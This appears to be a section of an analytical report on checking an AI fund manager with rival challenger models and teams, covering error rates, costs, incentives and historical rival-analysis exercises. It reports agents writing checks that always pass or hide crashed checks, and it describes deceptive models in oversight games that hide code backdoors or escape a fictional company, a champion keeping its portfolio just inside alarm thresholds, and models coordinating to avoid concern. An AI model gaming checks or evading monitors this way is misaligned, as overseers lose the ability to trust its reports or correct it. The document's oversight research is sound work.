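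AI can be much better at checking financial models than at building them. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on building 101 financial models from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the spreadsheets, including some by two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, but when human experts assessed 12 of the spreadsheets, they agreed with 96.4% of the AI judge's 1,152 verdicts. The judge flagged 1.8% of the items that were fine and missed 11.1% of the faults.

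But the judge had an easier job than a challenger would. It applied 109 written criteria, such as whether a formula contains a number that belongs in the list of assumptions. The researchers, not the judge, checked whether the final figures were right, using an answer key that a fund wouldn't have.

About 92% of the judge's objections were justified, partly because about a fifth of the items were faulty. If only 0.5% of the items had been faulty, the same judge would have been right in about one objection out of five. That is far better than one in 51, but even a careful checker raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

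Poeltl and colleagues also tested the judge on deliberate faults, with one sound and one faulty example for each criterion. It missed 3.4% of these faults, compared with 11.1% of those in the agents' real work. A fund that used only planted faults to measure a challenger's catch rate would probably overestimate that rate, even if its staff tried to make the faults hard to spot.

When the researchers had Fable 5.1 regrade 303 spreadsheets, its scores correlated closely with Sol's (0.90), but Fable was stricter in 60% of their disagreements. Sol, the weaker judge, may have missed faults that Fable noticed, although no expert checked those cases.

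Someone other than the champion should write the simple checks. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is always true of an average. In another task, an agent running Grok 4.6 built a master warning that counted the checks marked "FAIL". The warning showed "OK" when a check had crashed, because a crashed check displays an error code rather than "FAIL".

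### Specialists

A team that could never match the champion at managing a whole fund might match it at one part of the job. In one version of the earlier example, a higher estimate of volatility alone produced Challenger B's $100 billion divergence. A specialist that only estimates volatility could have revealed the same divergence if the office had put its estimate into the champion's calculation.

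Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that small specialist models contain information that larger models lack. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from answers written by a smaller one. The small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the large ones had 7 to 9 billion. Because the small models had already trained on the task, they started ahead, with 79.2% of answers correct against the large models' 75.1%. After training on the small models' imperfect answers, the large models reached 82.5%.

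The large models gained more when the errors of teacher and student differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy between teacher and student. They caution that they have not shown that the difference in errors causes the gain.

This experiment was about teaching, but its averages also give a rough idea of how well a small model would do as a challenger. Large models trained on the correct answers scored 86.3%. Counting every question that either the large or the small model got right seems to raise the figure to 89.2%. If so, the small model was right on about a fifth of the questions that the large model got wrong, which is much worse than the weaker challenger in the invented example, which caught 63% of errors. On about 10% of all questions, the small model was wrong and the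 large model was right, which makes three or four false alarms for each real one. These were small models answering language questions, so the result may not carry over to a fund.

Specialists can also abstain on decisions outside their specialty. Suppose a specialist answers only 300 of the 1,000 decisions, is wrong on 1% of those, and makes errors unrelated to the improved champion's. It raises four or five alarms a year, and a third of them are real. It can't catch errors in the other 700 decisions, but it adds little to the office's workload. A general model that could reliably detect which decisions were beyond its ability would be useful in the same way.

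But a fund that relied on specialists alone would miss errors in how the parts connect. AXA Rosenberg's coding error, for example, lay in the link between the risk model and the optimiser, and experts who examined only one of the two might well have found nothing wrong.

### The reference portfolio as a challenger

The simplest challenger is a reference portfolio of index funds, which needs no model and shows what the fund could earn without any skill. New Zealand's national fund has used one since 2010. The board sets the mix at 80% shares and 20% bonds, with foreign currencies fully hedged, according to NZ Super Fund's *Reference Portfolio*. Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation's *Guardians of NZ Super releases 2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the latest five-yearly review left the mix unchanged.

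NZ Super Fund's managers run about half the fund passively and depart from its reference portfolio only where they expect to do better after costs. The fund's *Actual Portfolio* lists the questions they ask about each investment, including how different it is from the reference portfolio and whether public markets offer an alternative. A fund with an AI manager could require written answers to the same questions, and human auditors could check many of the answers.

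The table shows how the managers did against their simple rival. The figures for the first three years come from NZ Super Fund's *Media statements* and two articles from the investment news site AI-CIO, *NZ Super Fund Posts 15% Return for Fiscal 2024* and an earlier one. Those for the last two years come from the NZ Super Fund and the Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation, the body that manages it.

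| Year to June | NZ Super | Reference portfolio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −6.99% | −14.2% | +7.2 |
| 2023 | 11.9% | 12.03% | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 14.94% | 15.13% | −0.2 |
| 2025 | 11.84% | 10.87% | +1.0 |
| 2026 | 14.17% | 14.27% | −0.1 |

The managers trailed in three of the five years but finished well ahead because of one year. Their average lead was about 1.6 points a year, with a t-statistic of only 1.1, so five years isn't enough to tell skill from luck. The 20-year record to June 2025 is more persuasive. The fund earned 9.92% a year against 8.35% for the reference portfolio, though the earliest of those years predate the reference portfolio. The managers don't expect to keep up that pace. They aim to beat the reference portfolio by 0.9 points a year over 20 years, down from 1.0 before July 2026, according to NZ Super Fund's *Passive benchmark*.

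The latest shortfall came from a deliberate departure from the benchmark. Portfolio.hu's *Figyelmeztetést küldött a piacoknak a világ legsikeresebb állami alapja* (2026) reports that the fund held less in American shares than its benchmark in a year when the S&P 500 rose by more than 20%. Jo Townsend, the chief executive, said American shares had returned nearly twice their 20-year average over the past two years, and she expects returns to fall back towards that average. The reference portfolio did better that year, but her forecast may still prove correct.

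A reference portfolio is a crude check on single decisions because it doesn't change from day to day, but it can reveal gross errors. If an AI manager suddenly proposed to hold 20% in shares, or to put 15% of the fund into one company, the distance from the 80:20 mix would raise an alarm without the need for a forecast. The comparison would probably not reveal a fault like AXA Rosenberg's, which made portfolios somewhat riskier than intended but not absurd.

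A reference portfolio cannot copy a mistake from the champion's training data, because it isn't trained on data. But a company makes up more of the portfolio's index funds as its share price rises, so in a bubble the portfolio could own too much of the same overpriced companies as the champion and many other investors.

### Good decisions that look like mistakes

In the year to June 2022, NZ Super lost half as much as its reference portfolio because its investments differed from that portfolio. A review office that treated such differences as faults would have tried to block some of the decisions that reduced the loss.

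A weaker AI challenger has the same problem. Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models' work. They used the answers from each company's most accurate model as an answer key, then compared the resulting marks with the other models' true accuracy. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

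Suppose a judge marks a champion by how often their answers agree. If the judge is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and its errors are unrelated to the champion's, a champion that is wrong on 5% gets a mark of 77%, one that is wrong on 0.5% gets 79.7%, and a perfect one gets 80%. A tenfold fall in the champion's errors therefore raises its mark by only 2.7 percentage points. A much worse model that made exactly the judge's mistakes would get 100%. A fund that promoted or rewarded its AI manager for agreeing with a weaker challenger would therefore push it towards the challenger's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against true answers, which a fund could do with dated forecasts once the outcomes are known.

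Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and a Llama model from Meta on 67%. But on multiple-choice questions with known answers, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The spreadsheet researchers found no sign of such favouritism. An agent running Fable 5.1 trailed one running GPT-6 Astra by about 11 points under either company's judge. Their detailed written criteria may have helped prevent favouritism.

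Human reviewers can also mistake a good decision for a bad one. Suppose the office's staff recognise 90% of real errors and wrongly block 10% of the good decisions they review. The table shows what they would do with the weaker challenger's alarms.

| | Champion wrong on 5%, ρ = 0.1 | Champion wrong on 0.5%, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors blocked per year | 28 | 3.6 |
| Good decisions blocked per year | 18 | 20 |

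Most of the office's interventions help when it checks the older champion. With the improved one, the office blocks more than five good decisions for each bad one, although its staff are no less skilled. Its interventions may still be worthwhile, but only if the average error costs more than about five and a half times as much as a wrongly blocked decision.

Staff may also stop taking the alarms seriously, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. At a precision of 2%, a reviewer who handled 50 alarms in a year would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing a real error. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. Any estimate of how quickly alarm fatigue would affect people who oversee an AI investor is a guess. Airport baggage screeners face a similar problem, and some airports insert images of imaginary weapons into the X-rays to keep them alert. A review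 office could plant faults in its queue for the same reason.

### When the champion hides its mistakes

All of this assumes an honest champion. One that conceals its mistakes, perhaps because its training rewarded impressive reports, would be harder to check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model, the Houdini, tries to get past another, the Guard.

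They rated the models on the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general rating from a public leaderboard and, for each game, separate ratings for how well it played Houdini and Guard. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

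| Game | Houdini's goal | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time.

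The results were somewhat more encouraging in the game with hidden faults. More capable Houdinis were better at writing faults that worked, but the Guards were no less likely to find a working fault when a more capable Houdini had written it. Engels and colleagues point out that the games were simple, that they had instructed the models to deceive, and that simulating an escape is different from actually escaping.

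These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary errors, because an honest champion isn't trying to defeat the check. The champion also can't talk a challenger out of its portfolio if the challenger submits first, but can still persuade the review office. However, a champion that is much more capable than a simple challenger could predict what the challenger will propose and keep its own portfolio just within the alarm threshold. If the reference portfolio were published, the champion could do this without having to predict it.

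Some research on peer prediction suggests that weak checkers may cope better with dishonest models than the games imply. Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps someone predict another model's answer, so nobody needs to know the truth. Suppose a small model puts a 50% chance on Challenger A forecasting lower inflation, then raises it to 80% after reading the champion's analysis. If Challenger A does forecast lower inflation, the champion scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, under one common rule. A made-up analysis would usually help less in predicting an honest rival's answer.

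*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports experiments in which this method resisted deception better when the participating models were further ahead of the expert, and when there were more of them. The paper describes the first result as surprising, since a wider gap normally makes oversight harder.

Peer prediction could give a fund a cheap way to detect dishonesty, but it detects mistakes poorly. If all the models share a misconception, each model's answers predict the others' very well, so they all score well. A model with an insight that no rival has had earns no credit for it, and may even lose credit if the insight leads the expert to mispredict the rivals' answers.

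### What happens as the gap widens

The spreadsheet experiment also shows that mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet disappear first as models improve. Poeltl and colleagues sorted the attempts with wrong final figures by cause. Among the 12 agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 85% of these failures came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Among the eight agents running other models, the figures were 52% and 47%.

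Simple checks are best at finding faults that stronger models make less often. One agent let a product's share of customers grow past 100%, which a rule capping shares at 100% would have caught, but the researchers blamed a missing sense check for only 2% of the failures. Misreadings are more common, and rival agents can make the same one. On one task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for the movement in cash, which was 26.4 million. Comparing those seven answers with one another would not have revealed the error, but a patient human who reread the question might have noticed it.

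Engels and colleagues' model of skill helps explain why some weak checkers remain useful. They found that ability at a task stays flat until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rises, then levels off when it can't improve further. They tested this with a counting game that has a known winning strategy, and once a model had found the strategy, a more capable one gained no advantage. Adding up portfolio weights is a task of this kind, so a simple program will check the total as well in 20 years as it does today.

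Forecasting returns is harder to classify. If returns are mostly luck, even a superb forecaster may soon reach the limit of what can be predicted, and a mediocre one may come close to it. A gap in general ability would then matter less than it seems, but the office would also find it nearly impossible to show which forecast was better.

The evidence suggests the following division of labour.

| Challenger | Errors it is likely to catch | If the champion becomes much better |
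|---|---|---|
| Reference portfolio | Extreme concentration, sudden jumps in risk | Still works, but the champion can easily stay within its limits |
| Simple checks of data and arithmetic | Wrong units, breached limits, optimiser faults | Still accurate, but there are fewer such errors to find |
| Specialist | Errors in one component | Useful until the champion overtakes it at that component |
| Weaker general model | Any error, if its own mistakes are different | False alarms bury the real ones |
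| Equally capable rival | Subtle errors of forecasting and judgement that the two don't share | About half its alarms stay real, but only if it improves as well |

The first three are worth having at any level of ability, because they raise few alarms and auditors can understand them. A weaker general model needs closer supervision. The office could limit it to flagging very large gaps and track what share of its alarms turn out to be real. If that share kept falling, the fund would have to improve the model, narrow its job or retire it.

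On the figures used here, a fund would do better to upgrade the champion than to wait for an equally capable challenger. The old champion makes 50 errors a year, and its equally capable challenger misses 31 of them, while the new champion would make only five even with no challenger. Waiting makes sense if the fund fears a single catastrophic error more than many ordinary ones, or if it doubts that the new champion's error rate is really 0.5%, which it would have few ways to check without a capable challenger.

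## What do rival teams cost, and how should they be paid?

Two well-staffed rival teams would add perhaps an eighth to the cost of running the example fund. Their false alarms could cost more than the teams themselves, because a good trade loses money while it waits for review. The choice between challengers therefore depends heavily on how fast the review office works.

### What one team costs

For scale, Norway's fund cost 7.5 billion kroner to manage in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*, or 0.038% of its assets. The table converts the main items at the year-end exchange rate and rounds them.

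| Norwegian fund's costs, 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Staff | 245 |
| Basic fees to outside managers | 174 |
| Performance fees to outside managers | 117 |
| IT, systems and data | 85 |
| Safekeeping of shares and bonds | 44 |
| Research, consultants and lawyers | 28 |
| Other, including central bank overheads | 53 |
| Total | 747 |

At the same rate, a $1 trillion fund would cost about $380 million a year. Norway's staff costs came to roughly $330,000 per employee, excluding a one-off accounting change. That figure helps estimate the cost of a rival team, although the budget below is invented.

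| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who build and maintain the model | 30 people | $10 million |
| Separate data and systems | A seventh of Norway's spending | $12 million |
| Computing | 1,000 decisions, three runs each, $1,000 a run | $3 million |
| Total | | $25 million |

Two such teams would cost $50 million, or 13% of the fund's other costs. Norway's finance ministry caps most of the fund's management costs, and in 2025 the managers spent about $150 million less than the cap, so the fund could afford both teams.

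The computing budget is deliberately generous. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 and about 25 hours on their 150 AI agents, or roughly $10 per agent. The human study they repeated in similar form took about 27 person-years, which would cost nearly $9 million at the Norwegian fund's rates. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the AI agents, since the $1,558 presumably leaves out the researchers' own time and the data subscription. If a fund could get an investment analysis for $10, a year of answers from a challenger would cost $10,000.

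N-version programming, which the missile-defence experiments tested, was once too expensive for most users. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* puts the cost of N independent versions at about N times the cost of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create. But people still have to review the disagreements between versions. If five reviewers at Norwegian pay spend two weeks on an alarm, the review costs about $70,000, seven times as much as that year of $10 answers.

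### Costs that don't appear in the budget

A review also delays the trade. For Challenger B's $100 billion gap, a two-week wait had an expected cost of about $12 million if the champion was right. Smaller gaps cost much less, because the loss grows with the square of the gap.

If the fund gives challengers real money to invest, it may also give up returns. A challenger that manages $1 billion and earns one percentage point less than the champion costs the fund $10 million a year. Norway pays outside managers an average of 0.29% of the money they handle, so fees at that rate would add about $3 million.

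Rival teams also increase the number of people who know what the fund is about to buy. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that price movements between the start and completion of its share trades cost it $1.4 billion in 2025. If leaks raised that cost by a tenth, the fund would lose about another $140 million a year, nearly three times the budget for both rival teams. The teams don't need to know when or how fast the fund will trade, so the fund can withhold those details.

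### Which challenger is the better buy?

Suppose each of the champion's 50 yearly errors costs $20 million. The equally capable challenger described earlier catches 19 of them, and the weaker one, whose mistakes are more different from the champion's, catches about 31. If the fund avoids the whole cost of every error caught, the equal challenger saves $380 million with 38 reviews. The weaker one saves about $626 million with 213. The two are equally good value when a review costs

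(626 − 380) / (213 − 38) = $1.4 million

The table shows the yearly savings after paying for the reviews and a $25 million team.

| Cost of one review | Equal challenger | Weaker challenger |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $351 million | $580 million |
| $1 million | $317 million | $388 million |
| $1.4 million | $302 million | $303 million |
| $3 million | $241 million | −$38 million |

Fixed costs matter to this choice only if they differ between the two teams. If the equal challenger's team cost $60 million a year more, perhaps because it needed the most expensive AI models, the weaker challenger would be the better buy as long as a review cost less than $1.75 million.

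Staff time costs far less than $1.4 million per review, but a two-week delay costs that much when the models differ by about 3.5 percentage points of the fund and the champion is right. When they differ by more, the weaker challenger is worth having only if the office works faster or lets part of the trade go ahead.

The calculation also assumes, too optimistically, that the office avoids the full cost of every error. Earlier, the office's staff recognised 90% of real errors. If fixing an error then saves only half its cost, because the right trade is uncertain or prices have moved, each error caught is worth $9 million instead of $20 million. The break-even cost of a review falls to about $630,000.

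The office also blocks some good decisions. At the earlier rate of 10%, it would wrongly block about two a year with the equal challenger and 18 with the weaker one. If each mistake costs $5 million, the break-even falls again, to about $170,000. Staff time uses up $70,000 of that, and a two-week delay uses up the other $100,000 when the gap is only about one percentage point, too small to raise most alarms. On these more realistic assumptions, the equal challenger is usually better value.

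Both results depend on the invented cost of $20 million per error. Norges Bank Investment Management recorded 178 unwanted incidents in 2025, such as IT failures and a breach of mandate by an outside manager, with a total financial impact of about $14 million. By that measure, $1 billion a year in errors looks far too high. But property investments reduced the return of the fund it manages by 0.46 percentage points relative to the benchmark that year, or roughly $9 billion. It's hard to say how much of that shortfall came from mistakes and how much from bad luck.

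The equal challenger covers the cost of its team and the reviewers' time once the average error costs about $3.4 million. This assumes that a wrongly blocked decision always costs a quarter as much as an error, and it leaves out the cost of delays. A fund that expects to catch mostly clerical mistakes should buy simple automatic checks instead.

### When replacing the champion pays for itself

If a challenger turns out to be better than the champion, the fund has to decide whether to switch. Digalakis and colleagues examine that decision for a lender whose challenger uses new data. The old records lack this data, so waiting for more loans gives the lender a better model but leaves less time to benefit from it.

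In their simplest version, n loans arrive each month for T months. If the lender switches in month t, and the challenger then earns G(t) more per loan than the champion, the total value is

n × (T − t) × G(t) − c × n × T − S

Here c is the cost per loan of the new data, which the lender pays before and after the switch, and S is the one-off cost of switching. Digalakis and colleagues assume that G(t) rises quickly at first and then levels off, as the accuracy of many models does with more data.

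For example, suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month for five years, and the challenger's extra gain per loan after t months is $10 − $20/√t. The challenger does worse than the champion for the first three months, and the best time to switch is month 18. It then earns $5.29 more per loan for 42 months, or about $222,000 in total. If the data costs $3 per loan and switching costs $20,000, the total cost is $200,000 and the project makes about $22,000. If the data costs $4 per loan, the total cost is $260,000, so the project loses about $38,000 and is not worth starting.

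The best month to switch depends on learning speed, not the price of the data, because the lender pays the same total whenever it switches. Costs determine whether the project is worthwhile. They also affect the best month if the lender has to pay for repeated retraining or if data costs more before the switch than after it.

Digalakis and colleagues tested the theory on 705,302 loans that LendingClub, an American lending platform, made between 2014 and 2017. About 21% of the borrowers defaulted. The champion used seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as income and credit score. The challenger also used 22 others, including the borrower's number of bank cards and LendingClub's own grade. The researchers retrained the challenger each time the number of loans had roughly doubled, which keeps the total computation for training at about the same scale as a single final run.

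The researchers tried two kinds of challenger. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, learned quickly, and with a high assumed training cost the best time to switch was after about 7,500 loans. LightGBM, a more complex method, learned more slowly, and with an assumed training cost only a fifteenth as high the best time to switch was after about 31,500 loans. A single evaluation at 7,500 loans worked well for logistic regression but poorly for LightGBM.

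The simple model also earned more overall, despite its higher training costs, because it became useful sooner. The researchers measured costs relative to the value of greater accuracy, not in dollars, so the results show how timing and costs interact but don't give a budget that a lender could copy.

A fund with an AI manager may have little time to recover the cost. If the lender's new model would be obsolete after one year instead of five, the lender would gain at most about $12,000 from it, while the data alone would cost $36,000 at $3 per loan. Leading AI models now change several times a year, so a fund that switched whenever a better one appeared might never recover its costs.

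Digalakis and colleagues treat the period before the switch as a cost because their challenger does nothing useful until it replaces the champion, but a fund's challenger catches errors while it waits. If the fund promotes the challenger, it needs a new check, and the old champion could take over that role.

### How many rivals, and what can they share?

Each additional challenger catches fewer new errors, because the earlier ones have caught the easiest. The table starts with the equal challenger's 19 catches out of 50, and its last two columns use different assumptions about later challengers. In the middle column, each new challenger catches 38% of the errors that the others have missed. In the last column, every model misses the same half of the champion's errors, and each challenger catches 76% of what remains of the other half.

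| Challenger | New errors caught if blind spots differ | New errors caught if half fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 19 |
| Second | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| Third | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Catching a new error is worth about $9 million on the more realistic assumptions. A team costs $25 million, and its false alarms cost about $12 million more in wrongly blocked decisions and reviewers' time, so it has to catch about four new errors a year to pay for itself. By that standard, the fund should hire four teams if they miss different errors, and two if every team misses the same half of the errors.

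The second case is probably closer to the truth, because going from three programs to five added little in the voting experiments described earlier. A second challenger also helps the office judge which model is wrong, a benefit not included in the table. Two teams therefore seem a sensible start, with a third added only if tests show it catches planted faults the others miss. Digalakis and colleagues leave the case of several competing challengers to future research.

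Teams could save money by sharing data or building on the same AI model. For two equally accurate models with a 5% error rate, a rise in the correlation between their errors, ρ, reduces the number of errors caught by 47.5 times that rise. At $9 million per error, that costs the fund

47.5 × $9 million × rise in ρ = $427 million × rise in ρ

Sharing that saves $10 million is worthwhile only if it raises ρ by less than about 0.02. No fund could measure ρ that precisely from 50 errors a year, so it would have to rely on judgement. Sharing a base model isn't worth the saving, because using different language models is the best-supported way to keep the teams from making the same errors. The case for sharing market prices is stronger, because the fund can cheaply check them against a second source.

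The teams can more safely share things that don't influence their models' answers, such as office space, security and perhaps a data centre. A breakdown might stop all the models at once, and five of the nine significant incidents at Norway's fund in 2025 involved IT system failures. But the fund will notice if a model stops answering, which is much easier to spot than a wrong answer from several models at once.

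### Three ways to pay a team

The most obvious bonus rewards a team when its shadow portfolio beats the champion's. Norway pays some of its outside managers roughly this way, giving them a share of their excess return up to a cap. But those managers invest real money, unlike challengers, whose portfolios exist only on paper.

A team can also raise its expected bonus without any skill by taking bigger bets. Say it receives 10% of any outperformance on an imaginary $1 billion and pays nothing if it falls short. If its returns differ from the champion's by a typical 2 percentage points a year, it would earn an average bonus of about $800,000 from luck alone. If bigger bets raise the typical difference to 8 points, the average bonus rises to $3.2 million. Those bets would also cause many more false alarms for the review office.

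A team that earns a bonus for beating the champion has a reason to keep quiet about the champion's mistakes. If the team finds that the champion is using last year's accounts, reporting the error will improve the champion's results and reduce the team's bonus.

Paying the team for each disagreement encourages it to speak up whether or not the champion is wrong. At $50,000 per alarm, a team that disagreed with all 1,000 decisions would earn $50 million. It would catch every bad decision, but only 5% of its alarms would be correct, no better than if it had picked decisions at random.

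A bonus for confirmed errors comes closest to what the fund wants. The team receives a bonus b when the office confirms an error and pays a penalty f for each false alarm. If it thinks the champion is wrong with probability q, an alarm is worth raising when

q × b > (1 − q) × f, or q > f / (b + f)

The fund can set this threshold to match its costs. If a review costs $180,000 and finding an error is worth $9 million, the fund should want every alarm with at least a 2% chance of being right. A bonus of $98,000 and a penalty of $2,000 would give the team the same threshold. An office that can't handle that many alarms should raise the penalty.

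When two teams catch the same error, the fund could split the bonus between them. Each team then earns twice as much for an error that the other misses, which gives it a reason to look in different places.

However, the office can confirm a wrong number much more easily than a bad forecast. A team that relied on bonuses for confirmed errors would spend its time looking for misplaced decimals and neglect questions about inflation. Its income would also fall as the champion improved. If the champion made five errors a year and the team caught two, the team would earn $196,000 in bonuses, far less than its $25 million in costs.

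Most of the payment should be a fixed fee. The fund could add bonuses for finding planted faults, since their number doesn't fall as the champion improves, and use a proper scoring rule to set payments for dated forecasts. Someone other than the champion's builders has to decide which errors count as confirmed. Otherwise the builders could refuse to confirm any, or leave easy ones for a friendly team to find.

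### Why a paid rival might copy the champion

A fixed fee doesn't remove every bad incentive, since the team still wants the fund to renew its contract. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy others and ignore their own information. They assume that skilled managers tend to see the same truth, while unskilled ones see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree therefore both look skilled. If they turn out to be wrong, they can "share the blame" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*).

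An invented example shows how this could damage a fund's check. A trade will gain $100 million if it works and lose $200 million if it doesn't, and everyone initially gives it a 60% chance of working. Each team has an even chance of being skilled, and doesn't know whether it is. A skilled team's analysis is right 90% of the time and an unskilled team's 50%, so a team's analysis is right 70% of the time on average.

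The champion's analysis is favourable, which raises the chance of success to 78%. The rival team sees the champion's answer, but its own analysis is unfavourable. The two findings cancel out and the chance returns to 60%. At that chance the trade has an expected loss of $20 million, so the rival team should object.

But the fund will judge the team by whether its answer matched the outcome. It will think the team 64% likely to be skilled if the answer was right, and 17% likely if it was wrong. Endorsing the trade gives the team an average rating of 45%, and objecting gives it 36%, so the team endorses a trade that it expects to lose money.

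These numbers come from a version of the model in which the teams' findings are unrelated once the true outcome is known. Scharfstein and Stein believed that teams would herd only if their findings were related. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case. In the symmetric version used here, that case is a trade that starts with exactly an even chance of success.

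Hiding the champion's answer solves the problem in this example. The rival team then has only its own unfavourable analysis, so it gives the trade a 39% chance and gets the better average rating by objecting. Although secrecy prevents teams from copying the champion, they can still follow conventional wisdom. If everyone had started at 80%, the team would put the chance at 63% even after its unfavourable analysis, and would endorse the trade.

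In a later model, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* finds that decision makers herd less when they already have a strong reputation, and more when experts' information is highly correlated. A fund could use multi-year contracts so that a team doesn't fear losing its job over one unpopular answer. The second result is another argument against making the teams share their data. European legislators had a similar concern when they told bank supervisors to avoid causing herd behaviour.

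### Paying people to argue one side

After an alarm, the fund needs evidence for and against the trade. It could ask one impartial investigator to look for both, but an investigator paid according to the final decision may stop after looking for only one. Dewatripont and Tirole explained why in *Advocates* (1999).

Suppose a search for flaws and a search for supporting evidence each have a 60% chance of finding something. The office approves the trade if it receives only supporting evidence and blocks it if it receives only evidence of flaws. If it receives both kinds or neither, it chooses a cautious compromise. The fund can't observe effort, so it pays the investigator a bonus when the evidence leads to a clear decision.

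With one search, the investigator has a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides lowers the chance to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, because the second search might turn up contrary evidence and lead to a compromise. No bonus would be large enough to make the second search worthwhile.

Two advocates avoid this problem. One earns a bonus only if the office approves the trade, and the other only if it blocks the trade. Neither can earn anything without searching. When each search has only a 40% chance of success, an impartial investigator would do both searches if paid enough. If a search costs $1 million, the investigator would need bonuses averaging $6 million, while the two advocates would need only $2 million between them.

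*Partisan Advocates* extends this theory to contracts that also pay for information, and again finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones. But partisan agents are useful to a fund only if the office can verify their evidence and notice what they leave out. For example, the office can check whether a tax rule was misread, but not whether a prediction about the next decade is right.

The challenger should produce the best portfolio it can, without trying to oppose the champion. Its team should argue against the trade only after an alarm, while the champion's builders argue for it. If the team sets out to find fault with the champion from the start, the fund learns almost nothing from its objections. For example, if the team objected to 90% of good decisions and 95% of bad ones, an objection would raise the chance of an error from 5% to only 5.3%.

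### Team B

In 1976 the CIA tried using rival teams to estimate Soviet military power. A presidential advisory board believed the agency was playing down the threat. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to give outside experts the same secret material as the agency's own analysts, who became known as Team A.

Two of the outside groups studied technical subjects, air defence and missile accuracy, and caused little controversy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet goals and is the one most people mean by "Team B". The organisers chose members for it who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the official one.

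Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat. In places it treated missing evidence as a reason for alarm. When it found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already exist. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

Pipes continued to defend the exercise, and judgements about Soviet goals are much harder to check than estimates of bomber numbers. But a CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Both teams had made this mistake, and the rival team had pushed for estimates that were even further off. The findings reached the newspapers within weeks of the exercise, and in 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee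 criticised the one-sided choice of members.

A public fund might make the same mistake if a finance minister who distrusted AI, or one who had promised high returns, chose the rival teams. The fund could instead select teams by their methods and how well they find planted faults, without asking what they think of the champion. A parliamentary auditor could sign the contracts and pay the fees, so that neither the fund's managers nor the minister could punish a team for an unwelcome answer.

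Even if the fund chooses impartial people, the AI models could coordinate, for example by copying one another or settling on answers unlikely to raise concerns. The fund should therefore also prevent the models from communicating.
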